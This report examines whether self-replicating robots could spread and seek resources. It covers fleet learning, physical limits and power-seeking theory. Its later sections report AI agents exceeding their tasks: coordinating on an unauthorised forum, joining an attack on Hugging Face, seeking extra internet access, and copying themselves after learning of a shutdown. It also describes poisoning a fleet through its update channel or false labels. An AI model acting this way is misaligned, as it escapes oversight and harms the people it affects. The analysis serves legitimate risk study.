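Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was 9% more than a year earlier, a rate at which the number doubles in about eight years. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots during the year, but the total rose by only about 410,000, which implies that nearly a third of the new robots replaced retired ones. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Most industrial robots in China, by far the largest market, are fixed, single-purpose machines, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

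Humanoid robots are far less common, but their numbers are rising much faster. Counts for 2025 range from about 13,000 shipped, according to the research firm Omdia (reported in Fortune, 2026), to 16,000 installed, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

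Market researchers disagree about the totals, perhaps because they define "humanoid" differently. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments, while Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Both firms expect at least 50,000 for the whole year. If Counterpoint is right about 2025 and 2026, annual output is doubling roughly every seven months. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which would mean output doubling about every 14 months from 2026.

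Seven months is close to the auxons' doubling time, but the humanoids are not reproducing. If every humanoid vanished, factories would probably make almost as many next year, since people and conventional machinery do nearly all the work. The growth rate depends on investment and customers' orders. In a self-replicating population, by contrast, losing half the robots would cut the next year's output by about half.

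Few humanoids do work that could help make more of them. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments. Manufacturing accounted for 13% of Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026, and warehousing and logistics for 5%. Agibot, the largest maker, expects to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of the year, IT之家 reports. MERICS cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people.

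### Physical ceilings

A population that needed no imports would still meet physical limits. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) calculates several of them for the microscopic replicators of the grey goo scenario. Without those limits, a single replicator able to build its own mass in 100 seconds would spread everywhere and convert the biosphere into copies of itself in about two hours.

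Energy is one limit on how fast a robot population could grow. Living matter on land stores about 100 million joules per square metre, at least ten times what sunlight delivers to the same area in a clear eight-hour day. Ordinary rock contains almost no usable energy. Populations of replicators that had to rely on sunlight would therefore grow much more slowly than those that could use forests as fuel.

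Scarce elements could also limit how fast replicators copy themselves. The designs Freitas examined are up to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body, which he used to represent living matter, is 0.2% sulphur. A replicator might have to gather about 40 times its own weight in living matter to get enough sulphur, which could make copying up to 41 times slower. Freitas thought designers could avoid most shortages of other elements by choosing different materials.

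Waste heat turned out to be a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules of heat. The Earth's surface has to radiate this away along with the heat it gets from the Sun:

P_replicators + P_Sun = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here P is power, R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and T, in this equation only, is the surface temperature. More heat from replicators would raise the temperature. The replicators would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere while warming the Earth by only about 4°C. Freitas considered 4°C close to the level that climate monitoring would detect immediately. Faster replicators would give off more heat and be detected sooner.

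Growth under a ceiling on heat follows the same pattern as growth with a fixed supply of chips. In one of Freitas's examples, replicators that copy themselves in 100 seconds reach the ceiling after converting 0.001% of the biosphere. From then on they can convert only a fixed amount per day, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months. More efficient chemistry would allow faster conversion. In theory it could release a thousandth as much heat, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

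The energy limit applies most directly to large machines. Every new robot and factory needs power, and Binder's model suggests that power stations would be slow to multiply. Scarce elements matter too, but large machines can mine concentrated ores instead of sifting their surroundings, so their growth depends more on how many mines and refineries are working than on how common an element is.

Waste heat would not stop a robot population from reaching a billion. By Freitas's equation, warming the Earth by 4°C takes about 10¹⁶ watts of extra heat. Assuming each robot and its share of industry used 10 kilowatts, a billion robots would release 10¹³ watts, a thousandth of that amount. The population would have to double ten more times to release 10¹⁶ watts. Solar-powered robots would add even less heat, since much of the sunlight they used would have warmed the ground anyway. Robots that ran on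 coal or gas could warm the climate much sooner through their carbon dioxide emissions.

Heat is therefore a poor way to detect large robots multiplying, but observers would hardly need it, because they could easily see the mines, power lines and thousands of new factories. Freitas recommended constant monitoring because he was thinking of replicators too small to see.

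## How quickly could knowledge spread through networked robots?

Once someone has trained a robot to do a job, other robots of the same model can receive the skill in under a minute. The training takes hours of practice with physical objects, and adapting a skill to a different kind of body can take hours more. Knowledge could still spread through a robot population far faster than the population could grow, because even the fastest designs for self-copying machines of ordinary size need months to double their numbers.

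Robots can share knowledge by copying a trained model, by pooling their experience to train a shared one, or by adapting a skill learned in one kind of body to another. However, a system that schedules factory work, such as UBTECH's, can coordinate robots without teaching them anything.

### Copying a model to identical robots

Many recent general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The model's skills are stored in its weights. An operator can give a second robot of the same type those skills by copying the file that contains the weights, so the second robot doesn't have to practice them itself.

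The time this takes depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connections. If the file has S bits, each robot can receive c bits a second, and the server can send C bits a second in total, then n robots will all have the file after about

t = max(S/c, nS/C)

The robots' own connections set the pace in a small fleet, and the server sets it in a large one.

The robot model in *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model of about two billion weights, an image encoder, and a component of about 300 million weights that produces the movements. If the total is three billion weights, stored at two bytes each, the file is six gigabytes, or 48 billion bits. A robot with a connection of 100 million bits a second would receive it in eight minutes.

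The server would have to send a trillion bits a second to reach 10,000 robots in those eight minutes. A server limited to ten billion bits a second would need a little over 13 hours. But if each robot that had the file sent it to one new robot every eight minutes, the number of copies would double each round, and all 10,000 robots would have it after 14 rounds, or just under two hours.

Updates can be much smaller than the whole model. *SOP* (2026), which describes a system for training robots made by Agibot, reports an update size of 780 megabytes. The team kept updates small by leaving the language part of the model unchanged and sending only what the robots needed. An update of that size takes about a minute to send at 100 megabits per second. In a fleet of 16 robots, Wang and colleagues found that half of the updates had loaded within 38 seconds of release, and 99% within 55 seconds.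 Robots in both systems switched to the new version only between attempts at a task, so that their behaviour did not change during an attempt.

Some robots don't need their own copy of the model. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the model ran on cloud servers that controlled up to 96 robots over a dedicated link of 30 billion bits a second, so only the servers had to be updated. This makes sharing even faster, but a robot can't use the model if it loses its connection.

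### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, argues that digital systems have a large advantage over brains because they can be copied. What a brain has learned depends on the peculiarities of that brain, so its connection strengths would be of no use in another one. A pupil has to imitate what the teacher says and does, which is slow. Digital copies of a model have the same connections, so a change that helps one copy will have the same effect in all the others.

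Thousands of copies can therefore each study different data and work out how their weights should change. If they all adopt the average of those changes, each copy learns something from all of the data. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares this to a thousand students who each take a different university course and all end up knowing the content of every course.

Geoffrey Hinton estimates that digital copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits, according to an interview excerpt in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. A sentence contains about 100 bits, according to TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a set of notes on one of his talks. The ratio is ten billion, which fits his remark, quoted by Stellar Moments, that digital copies share information "billions of times more efficiently" than people can.

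The ratio compares message sizes, not learning speeds. The 780-megabyte update in *SOP* contains more than six billion bits, and the team released one after every 25 training steps, so few of those bits can have represented anything new about folding laundry. A short sentence such as "the lid unscrews to the left" can save someone who already knows about lids a lot of trial and error. Hinton's main point still holds, since a robot that receives the weights has the whole skill at once, unlike a person who attends a lecture.

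His argument also concerns copies sharing what they have learned, but robots first have to learn it. Software can read text as fast as its computers allow, while a robot learning to pack phones has to practice on actual phones, which takes two or three minutes each.

### Learning from pooled experience

Fleet learning trains a shared model on the pooled experience of many robots. The robots attempt tasks with the current model and upload recordings of their camera footage and arm movements. A central computer uses the recordings to adjust the model, then sends the new version to all the robots. This differs slightly from Hinton's scheme because the robots send raw experience instead of proposed changes to the weights.

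Sending raw experience takes much more bandwidth than sending updates. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the recording of one attempt to pack a phone filled 1.58 gigabytes, and each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes. The 96 robots produced about five billion bits a second, and 10,000 robots would produce more than 500 billion. A household robot that could upload only 20 million bits a second would need over ten minutes to upload four minutes of recordings, so it would have to compress them heavily or discard most of them.

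*SOP* reports an experiment with ten robots that shared one model while restocking groceries, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The robots practiced for three hours, and people could take over when one was about to fail. Afterward, the success rates were 94%, 96% and 98%, respectively. The team also trained fleets of one, two and four robots on the grocery task alone. The last column below multiplies the time each fleet took to reach 80% success by its number of robots.

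| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Time to reach 80% success | Total robot time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 minutes | 174 minutes |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 minutes | 253 minutes |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 minutes | 287 minutes |

Total robot time rose by about two-thirds as the fleet grew, whereas it would have fallen if sharing had made each hour of practice more valuable. Four robots learned sooner because they practised in parallel, but each robot-hour contributed less. The training computers may have been the bottleneck, since all three fleets used the same number of processors. Three fleet sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

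The kind of experience mattered more than the quantity. Adding 80 hours of human demonstrations to a weaker model's training data raised its success rate only from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The practice probably helped more because the recordings contained the model's own mistakes and people's corrections. A single robot can also produce such recordings, but more slowly.

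Wang and colleagues trained one model on eight tasks, including brewing tea, mixing cocktails and restocking shelves. Its average score rose from 0.76 to 0.95, with partial credit on the longer tasks. More than half of this improvement came before the fleet practiced. The team first trained the model on about 650 hours of stored recordings, using a method that learns from both success and failure, and this raised the score to 0.88. Four hours of practice by 16 robots, about 60 robot-hours in all, added the rest. A simpler method that started from the original model and used a similar amount of fleet practice reached 0.85.

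The largest and most recent of these experiments is described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026). Robots had to place a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone in a box and close it. Practice by 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, in 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. People operating the robots by remote control succeeded 75% of the time. While the 96 robots practised, nobody demonstrated the task or corrected their movements, but people labelled every attempt as a success or a failure and reset the table.

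Smaller fleets did much worse. With 16 robots the model reached 86.7%, and with eight it ended up below its starting level, perhaps because the fleet collected too few successes to learn from. Each robot practised for the same time whatever the fleet size, so 96 robots collected roughly six times as much experience as 16. The team would have needed to let the 16 robots practise six times as long to separate the effect of sharing from the effect of more data.

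The results also depended heavily on how the central computer used the recordings. It gave extra weight in training to moments in successful attempts that resembled the run-up to a failure. Without this step, the 16-robot fleet fell to 64.2%, well below where it had started, so pooled experience can make every robot in a fleet worse.

These results support fleet learning mainly as a way to gather useful experience in less time. All three experiments used Agibot robots. Agibot was involved in at least two of the experiments and has a commercial interest in showing that larger fleets learn better. A fleet of a million robots would gather experience very quickly, but if most of them did the same few jobs, much of that experience would be repetitive.

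### Robots with different bodies

Copying weights works between identical robots because the same command produces the same movement. That command would produce the wrong movement on a robot with longer arm segments or fewer fingers. Engineers therefore try to share the parts of a skill that do not depend on the body and adapt the rest to each robot.

*EgoScale* (2026) shows one way to do this. Its model represents arm movements as changes in the wrist's position and angle, which mean the same thing for any arm. For hands, small networks called adapters, the only parts specific to one body, translate between a shared core and each robot's joints. The team first trained the model on human hand movements, expressed as 22 joint motions, then adapted it to a Unitree G1 humanoid whose three-fingered hand has seven.

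Shared training of this kind needs recordings from many types of robot. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a project involving 21 institutions, assembled more than a million recordings from 22 types. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind adapted a model trained on the movements of one two-armed robot to another, a two-armed Franka. After further training on a small amount of data from the Franka, the model succeeded in 63% of attempts on average. Because of that further training, the result does not show how much of the skill came from the first robot.

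*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a better test. The team tested each of three robots on tasks that people had recorded only on another robot. Models trained on data from a single type of robot did poorly, while a model trained on data from all three did significantly better, so at least part of the skill had transferred between robots. The benefit depended on how much data the receiving robot already had.

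In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops robot models, reports that its model folded laundry with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although the company had never recorded those arms folding anything. According to The Decoder, it folded T-shirts with an 80% success rate. This matched the first attempts of the company's most experienced human operators, who had controlled many other robots but had not tried this task on these arms. The arms are heavier than the ones in the folding data and worse at precise grasps, and the model used strategies suited to them.

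In this experiment, the folding skill must have come from other robots, because the UR5e's data did not include folding. The model may still have learned to control the arms from other tasks. It failed one time in five, so the skill was usable but far from perfect.

Google DeepMind (2026) claims that its latest model that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed body in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* notes that, by the company's own figures, its robots are still slow and clumsy at the most intricate tasks.

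Adapting a model to a new type of robot takes a few hours, and engineers can then copy the adapted model to every other robot of that type. A self-replicating population could build its members to a few standard designs, so differences between bodies would slow it less than they slow today's robot industry.

### What slows the spread

Even robots of the same design differ in calibration and wear. The phone-packing model worked on two robots it had not trained on, which suggests that ordinary differences are manageable. But these runs lasted only hours, so they give little evidence of how well the model would work on robots with years of wear. During one working day, 22 of the 96 robots had at least one fault, from a lost network connection to a failed sensor or joint. The faults took up only 1.3% of the fleet's time, but they had to be handled one robot at a time because improving the model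 does not repair broken parts.

Unfamiliar surroundings are a harder problem. The fleet experiments tested robots on tasks they had practised, mostly in similar settings. About 70% of the objects in *SOP*'s grocery tests had probably appeared during a typical practice session. *Learning from Fleet Experience* found that an earlier stage of training on a single robot could make the model worse on other robots, possibly because it had adapted to one workstation and one operator's habits. A skill learned in a clean workshop could reach a robot in a muddy mine within seconds but fail there.

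A neural network can also lose old skills as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *SOP* gives every task an equal share of the training and mixes old recordings with new ones. Wang and colleagues left the large vision and language part of the model unchanged during fleet practice and took about half of the training examples from older data. These precautions worked for a few tasks over a few hours, but *SOP* does not show whether a fleet could keep adding skills this way. Operators could store a separate model for each skill, but then learning one skill would no longer help with another.

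Testing an update can take far longer than sending it. At two and a half minutes each, the 120 test attempts at packing phones would have taken about five robot-hours, not counting time to reset the table. Two failed, which is consistent with a true failure rate of about 0.5% to 6%. To establish with 95% confidence that a dangerous fault occurs in fewer than a fraction p of attempts, a tester needs about 3/p attempts without one. For a rate of one in 10,000, that means about 30,000 attempts, or 1,250 robot-hours at the same pace.

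A hundred robots could finish those tests in half a day, so a large fleet can test faster. It could also skip the tests. The system in Wang and colleagues' experiments sent a new version to all the robots after every 50 training steps, with people standing by to intervene. Robots whose goals gave no weight to human welfare would have reason to test whether a new version lowered production, but not whether it harmed people.

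### Shared errors and corrections

Suppose that each of 10,000 robots has a 1% chance of carrying a dangerous flaw. If the flaws arise independently, about 100 robots will have one, and the other 9,900 can keep working. If all the robots run the same model, there is a 99% chance that none of them has the flaw and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of flawed robots is 100 in both cases, but a flaw in the shared model can disable or misdirect the whole fleet at once.

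An attacker who gained control of the update channel could install a model on every robot as quickly as the operator can. They could also influence the fleet less directly by mislabelling its pooled experience. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* imitates the attempts that people label as successes, so enough false labels would teach the fleet to repeat failures. Training can also introduce dangerous behaviour without an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety, and its reward depends only on whether the robot completes the task.

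A shared model also lets the operator fix a problem in one place. If an update makes robots drop boxes, the operator can send out the previous version, which could replace the faulty one within a minute. This works only if the operator notices the fault, still controls the server, and can reach the robots. Robots working offline would keep the faulty version until they reconnected. Operators can limit the damage by sending each update to a few robots first, which again trades speed for safety. Regular updates also overwrite differences between robots, leaving less inherited variation for natural selection to act on.

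Machines can coordinate without sharing weights. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 software agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised forum and about 700 had joined an attack on another company, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the agents had been running in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. Large groups of AI agents can therefore find ways to work together that their operator did not intend. But these agents worked entirely on computers, so the episode gives no evidence that robots could pass physical skills to one another in this way or organise the mines and factories they would need to reproduce.

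## Would robots pursuing a goal without limit disregard human welfare?

Robots that competently pursued an unbounded goal would value human welfare only to the extent that the goal included it. If the goal left people out, the robots would leave them their land, water and power only where taking these would hinder the goal more than help it. It is less certain that trained AI systems would pursue any goal so single-mindedly. Software agents have already gone beyond their assigned tasks to acquire resources without being told to, but only on computers. This argument concerns goals that people assign, though selection among copies might produce goals that nobody assigned.

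### From a harmless goal to a harmful plan

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of the lecture, argues that such a robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. It would do these things because a robot that is switched off plays no more chess. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later separated the claim about what an AI might want from the claim about what it would do to get it. Together with Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, Omohundro's work gives this argument:

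1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so skill at running factories does not bring concern for people with it.
2. Space, matter, energy and time help with almost any goal. Getting more of them is therefore an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal.
3. A capable agent will recognise this and seek resources whenever they are worth more to its goal than they cost to get.
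4. If the goal is unbounded, the agent never has enough.
5. Anything the goal leaves out counts for nothing in itself. It affects the agent's plans only if it is useful or in the way.
6. People occupy land, use energy and can switch machines off, so some of the agent's best plans will take things from them or stop them from interfering.

The first step is only that such agents are possible. Bostrom makes a separate engineering claim, that an AI with a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with human values. In the third step, he expects unlimited expansion from a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can gather resources efficiently, conditions that popular versions of the argument often drop. He notes that agents without such efficient technology may find expansion a waste of the resources they already have.

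Self-replication matters here because it makes expansion easier. Bostrom's example is a space probe that copies itself. Whoever builds one working probe can settle a large part of the universe without building another, so expansion is worthwhile even if the extra resources have little value. Expansion would be harder for robots on Earth, since they would need sites, ores and power that people already own. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) lists trade among the ways to get resources from others, along with manipulation, theft and murder. Which of these an agent would choose depends on its goal and on the relative drawbacks of each method.

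Copying also changes what an agent has reason to protect. A population can survive the loss of a robot, so robots might readily sacrifice individual machines. Bostrom argues that for agents able to duplicate themselves, keeping the same goal matters more than keeping a particular body. That would give the robots a reason to resist an operator who tried to replace their shared goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues, however, that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, the robots could still have reason to seek resources, but their goal would be easier to correct.

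### A worked example

Suppose that a robot population makes steel in a region of 1,000 square kilometres. People farm 400 of these, and the other 600 are empty. Each square kilometre of factories makes *q* = 1,000 tonnes of steel a year. If the robots fill the empty land and also take *h* square kilometres of farmland, and the goal subtracts *c* tonnes for each square kilometre of farmland they take, their score is

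score = q(600 + h) − c·h

Each extra square kilometre of farmland the robots take changes the score by *q* − *c*, so they take all of it if *q* is larger than *c* and none if *q* is smaller. The table compares several goals, assuming for now that the farmers do not resist.

| Goal | Score if robots leave the farmland | Score if they take it | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise output | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | Take it |
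| Maximise output, with a cost of 200 per km² | 600,000 | 920,000 | Take it |
| Maximise output, with a cost of 1,200 per km² | 600,000 | 520,000 | Leave it |
| Make up to 500,000 tonnes | 500,000 | 500,000 | Either |

A penalty that protects the farmers at first may stop protecting them as the robots' technology improves. If better furnaces raised output to 1,500 tonnes per square kilometre, taking the farmland would score 1,020,000 even with a penalty of 1,200 per square kilometre, compared with 900,000 for leaving it. The designers would have to keep raising the penalty or forbid taking farmland altogether.

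The robots' designers would have to account for everything people need. If the goal protected fields but left out the river, the robots might leave the fields alone and divert the water. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) points out that concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to specify formally. Any attempt to write down everything people value will therefore probably have gaps.

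If the robots are certain of reaching 500,000 tonnes, the capped goal gives them no reason either to take the farmland or to leave it. But they would rarely be certain. Bostrom imagines an AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check their number and quality, because each check makes success slightly more likely and nothing in its goal counts against checking.

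The same could happen with steel. Suppose breakdowns leave a 2% chance of missing the target using the empty land alone, and using the farmland too would cut this to 0.1%. Robots that cared only about meeting the target would take the farms for that gain of 1.9 percentage points. A penalty for taking the farms would stop them if it were worth only about 2% of the value of meeting the target. With an unlimited goal, the penalty would have to outweigh 400,000 tonnes of steel, equal to two-thirds of everything made on the empty land. A cap therefore works much better when combined with a small penalty.

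For self-replicating robots, the cap must also apply to the whole population. If each robot may make at most 50 tonnes a year but can build more robots with the same allowance, total output has no limit.

The robots' early behaviour would give little warning of which goal they had. If they began on 10 square kilometres and doubled their area every year, they would take almost six years to fill the empty land. For most of that time, robots with a goal that ignored farmers would behave the same as robots with a goal that heavily penalised using farmland. Once the empty land was full, the robots with the goal that ignored farmers would need only about nine more months to cover the farms.

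If farmers could resist by sabotaging factories or calling in the police, the robots would lose steel by taking their land. The robots would then have a reason to take that resistance into account, even though their goal did not mention farmers. This would give people some protection for as long as they were strong enough to cause such losses.

Kovarik and colleagues argue that an informative model must let the agent modify or dismantle almost anything around it, and must not represent things people care about as ready-made options. Here, taking the farmland is one of the choices, so by their standards the example can show how the argument works but can't test whether the argument is true of the world. They doubt that anyone can build a model that is both rich enough to be informative and simple enough to solve. They take no position on whether virtually any goal would lead to human extinction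 if an AI pursued it to the extreme, and they do not say how much optimisation that would take.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The second step of the argument, that resources help with almost any goal, has a mathematical counterpart. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and rewards. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. A state's power is roughly the reward an agent could expect to collect starting there, averaged over the different rewards the agent might have.

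Write F(s) for the possible futures open to an agent in state *s*, and γ for the discount rate, which determines how much later rewards count. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states the central result in this form:

if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then Power(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ Power(s′, γ)

The symbol ≥ₘₒₛₜ compares two states, *s* and *s′*, across every possible way of shuffling the rewards among the states. It means that, under any assumption about which rewards the agent might have, at least as many shuffles give *s* more power than *s′* as give it less. By a related theorem, if two actions lead into separate regions and one region contains a copy of the other, moving into the larger region tends to be optimal.

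For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off or in one of three other final states, and each of the four has a different reward. The rewards can be assigned to the states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward belongs to a state where the agent is still on. In three-quarters of cases, therefore, it is optimal for the agent to avoid being switched off. With *n* other final states the fraction is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches one as *n* grows.

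Turner and colleagues' original guarantee covered only half of the shuffles. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this to three-quarters for one of their toy environments. It also suggests that dying immediately in Pac-Man would be optimal for perhaps one reward function in a million.

The theorems are sound but depend on assumptions that trained systems may not meet. They describe perfect decision-makers, but a trained robot makes mistakes and knows only part of its surroundings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that changing a setting can direct them towards different outcomes. Turner thinks useful training methods often have this property.

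A bigger limitation is that a theorem about "most" rewards does not estimate how many real robots would avoid being switched off. The theorems count every shuffle of the rewards equally, but developers do not choose rewards at random. A steel company would train its robots to stop when someone pressed the red button, and most of the rewards counted are nothing like those the company would use. Training may also produce a robot whose goal differs from the reward its developers chose. Turner describes how this could happen when a system learns an objective that was only correlated with success during training.

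"Power" in the theorems also means having options, which an agent can often keep without taking anything from anyone, for example by delaying a decision. The argument that people would lose farmland therefore depends on a further premise, that the robots' options leave people worse off.

### Is it worth the trouble?

A resource can be useful and still not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do badly if it stopped to gather resources on the way.

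Gallow, a philosopher, tests the general claim by imagining an agent with randomly chosen desires and asking what it would probably do. In any single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. This holds even if the choice is between calculating more digits of pi and stopping to use people as raw material, since the agent might dislike the interruption. Turner and colleagues' framework excludes such a dislike because its rewards do not depend on how the agent reaches a state.

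Gallow finds that, on average, the agent would lean towards keeping its present desires and choosing actions that have more certain outcomes or leave it more choices later. These effects can be small. In one example with three actions, the chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He finds no general tendency to seek resources or to survive, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that building a superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

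This is a serious problem for the claim that an AI with an unknown goal would probably seek resources. It matters less for the steelmaking robots, because their desires are not random. Whoever tells robots to maximise steel output has chosen a goal that more ore and power would plainly help achieve. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, but this is fairly easy to give when the goal is tonnes of steel. Gallow's point about the downsides of seeking resources still applies, since even steelmaking robots would leave the farms alone if fighting the farmers would lose them more steel than the land could yield.

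### Offspring that a robot could not control

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) argues that even an AI with an unbounded goal might refrain from gaining power. He models an economy without property rights, in which each agent can take everything from anyone weaker. People's strengths range from 0 to 1, and an AI that wants to make paperclips starts with a strength of 0.

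In the simplest version, the AI spends resources directly on becoming stronger. Let f(s) be the resources held by a person of strength *s*, and c(s) the cost of reaching that strength. The AI gains by becoming stronger whenever f(s) exceeds c′(s), the cost of the next small increase. If this is true at every level of strength, the AI ends up with everything.

Gans also assumes that an AI can improve only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must create one that specialises in gaining power. Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI has the same problem with the AIs it creates that people have with it. The specialist would become stronger than the paperclip AI, take its resources and use them to gain still more power. No paperclips would result, so the paperclip AI does better by never creating the specialist. It would still create AIs to research better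 ways of making paperclips, because those could not take its resources.

This reasoning applies to a robot deciding whether to build another robot if three conditions hold. The offspring must have different interests from its parent, want more resources than the parent and everyone weaker hold between them, and be stronger than the parent. A faithful copy of a steelmaking robot is no stronger than its parent, and it has the same interests if the goal is to maximise total steel output. If the goal is instead to maximise the steel that each robot makes itself, parent and copy compete for the same ore but are still equally strong.

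Under Gans's model, a robot therefore has little reason to avoid making exact copies of itself, which is how a manufacturing replicator grows. It has more reason to be cautious about building a new and stronger design, or about copying itself by a process that might alter its goal. Altered goals might be less of a risk for networked robots, because an update could restore the original goal if the offspring accepted it.

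The result also relies on the parent being almost sure that a powerful offspring would betray it. Suppose that a robot expects to make *r* tonnes of steel without such an offspring, *R* tonnes with a loyal one and nothing with a disloyal one. If *p* is the chance that the offspring is loyal, creating it gives a higher expected output whenever

p·R > r, or p > r/R

In the steel example, staying on the empty land yields 600,000 tonnes and taking the whole region yields a million, so the robot would need to be more than 60% sure of success to try for the whole region. If a powerful offspring could win enough land for 60 million tonnes, just over 1% would be enough. A robot that simply maximised expected output would accept lower odds as the possible gain grew, and an unbounded goal sets no limit on that gain.

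Gans doubts that an AI could bind its offspring to hand over what they gain any more easily than people could. He leaves open whether an AI could improve itself without creating a separate agent. If it could do so and keep its original goal, the danger would return. If his assumptions hold, the AI can get resources only by voluntary trade, and he concludes that people could not be worse off. That conclusion covers those who own what the robots buy, but tenants could still lose if robots bid up the price of land.

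### Goals that come from outside

Biology suggests another reason to doubt that machines would compete with people of their own accord. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that current AI systems pursue only goals that others give them, while living things work above all to maintain themselves. Bacteria gather energy and reproduce because those that failed to died out. A chess program has no such evolutionary history, and making it more intelligent would not by itself give it a will to survive.

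This is a good reply to stories in which a clever machine suddenly develops ambitions, but Omohundro's argument requires only an assigned goal. His chess robot protects itself because it has been told to play chess, not because it wants to live. Hossaini himself warns that simple machines able to seek energy and reproduce could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive species, without much intelligence.

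Another common reply is that a capable AI would understand what people meant by "make as much steel as possible". Turner answers that understanding the intention is different from acting on it. This is correct for a system that searches for whatever plan scores highest on a fixed formula. But many current agents run on language models that developers have trained to follow instructions as people intend them, so their understanding probably does affect their behaviour. Experiments are needed to measure how reliably it does so.

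### Do current AI agents seek resources without being told to?

Some evidence suggests that robots pursuing a goal without limit would disregard human welfare. When Shanghai AI Laboratory told AI models to keep a service running, some kept launching instances after they had enough. Launching instances was a sensible way to do the job, and the excess looks more like a failure to detect that the job was done than an attempt to gain power. The same mistake in a robot factory would still use up metal and electricity.

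In a few cases in the Fudan University experiments, a system copied itself after learning of a planned shutdown. These cases fit Omohundro's argument more closely. The team's success rates come from tests in which the researchers asked for copies, so they do not show how often systems would copy themselves unprompted.

The attack by software agents that METR investigated in August 2026 was much larger. OpenAI had been testing the agents on computer-security tasks, some of which could not be solved legitimately. About 58% of the agents went well outside their assignment and joined the attack on another company, Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, said in an interview that September that the agents had also worked hard to get better internet access, often reasoning that this general capability might help the group. Some gave up their own working environments to help others.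 This is consistent with Bostrom's suggestion that agents with many duplicates have less reason to protect any one of them.

The incident is a striking example of agents gathering resources because they might be useful later, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. But the 58% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent will exceed its task. The agents were in contact with each other, so their 1,200 decisions were not independent, and there was no comparison group with solvable tasks.

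The agents at OpenAI also had tasks that could be finished, so capping a goal may protect people less than the steel example suggests, especially if the robots cannot reach the target by permitted means. However, the agents did not have to build mines or fight farmers to get extra internet access. Robots would face such obstacles every time they expanded, and none of these three cases tested whether an AI system would still pursue resources that took so much effort to get.

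## Could reproduction change what the robots pursue?

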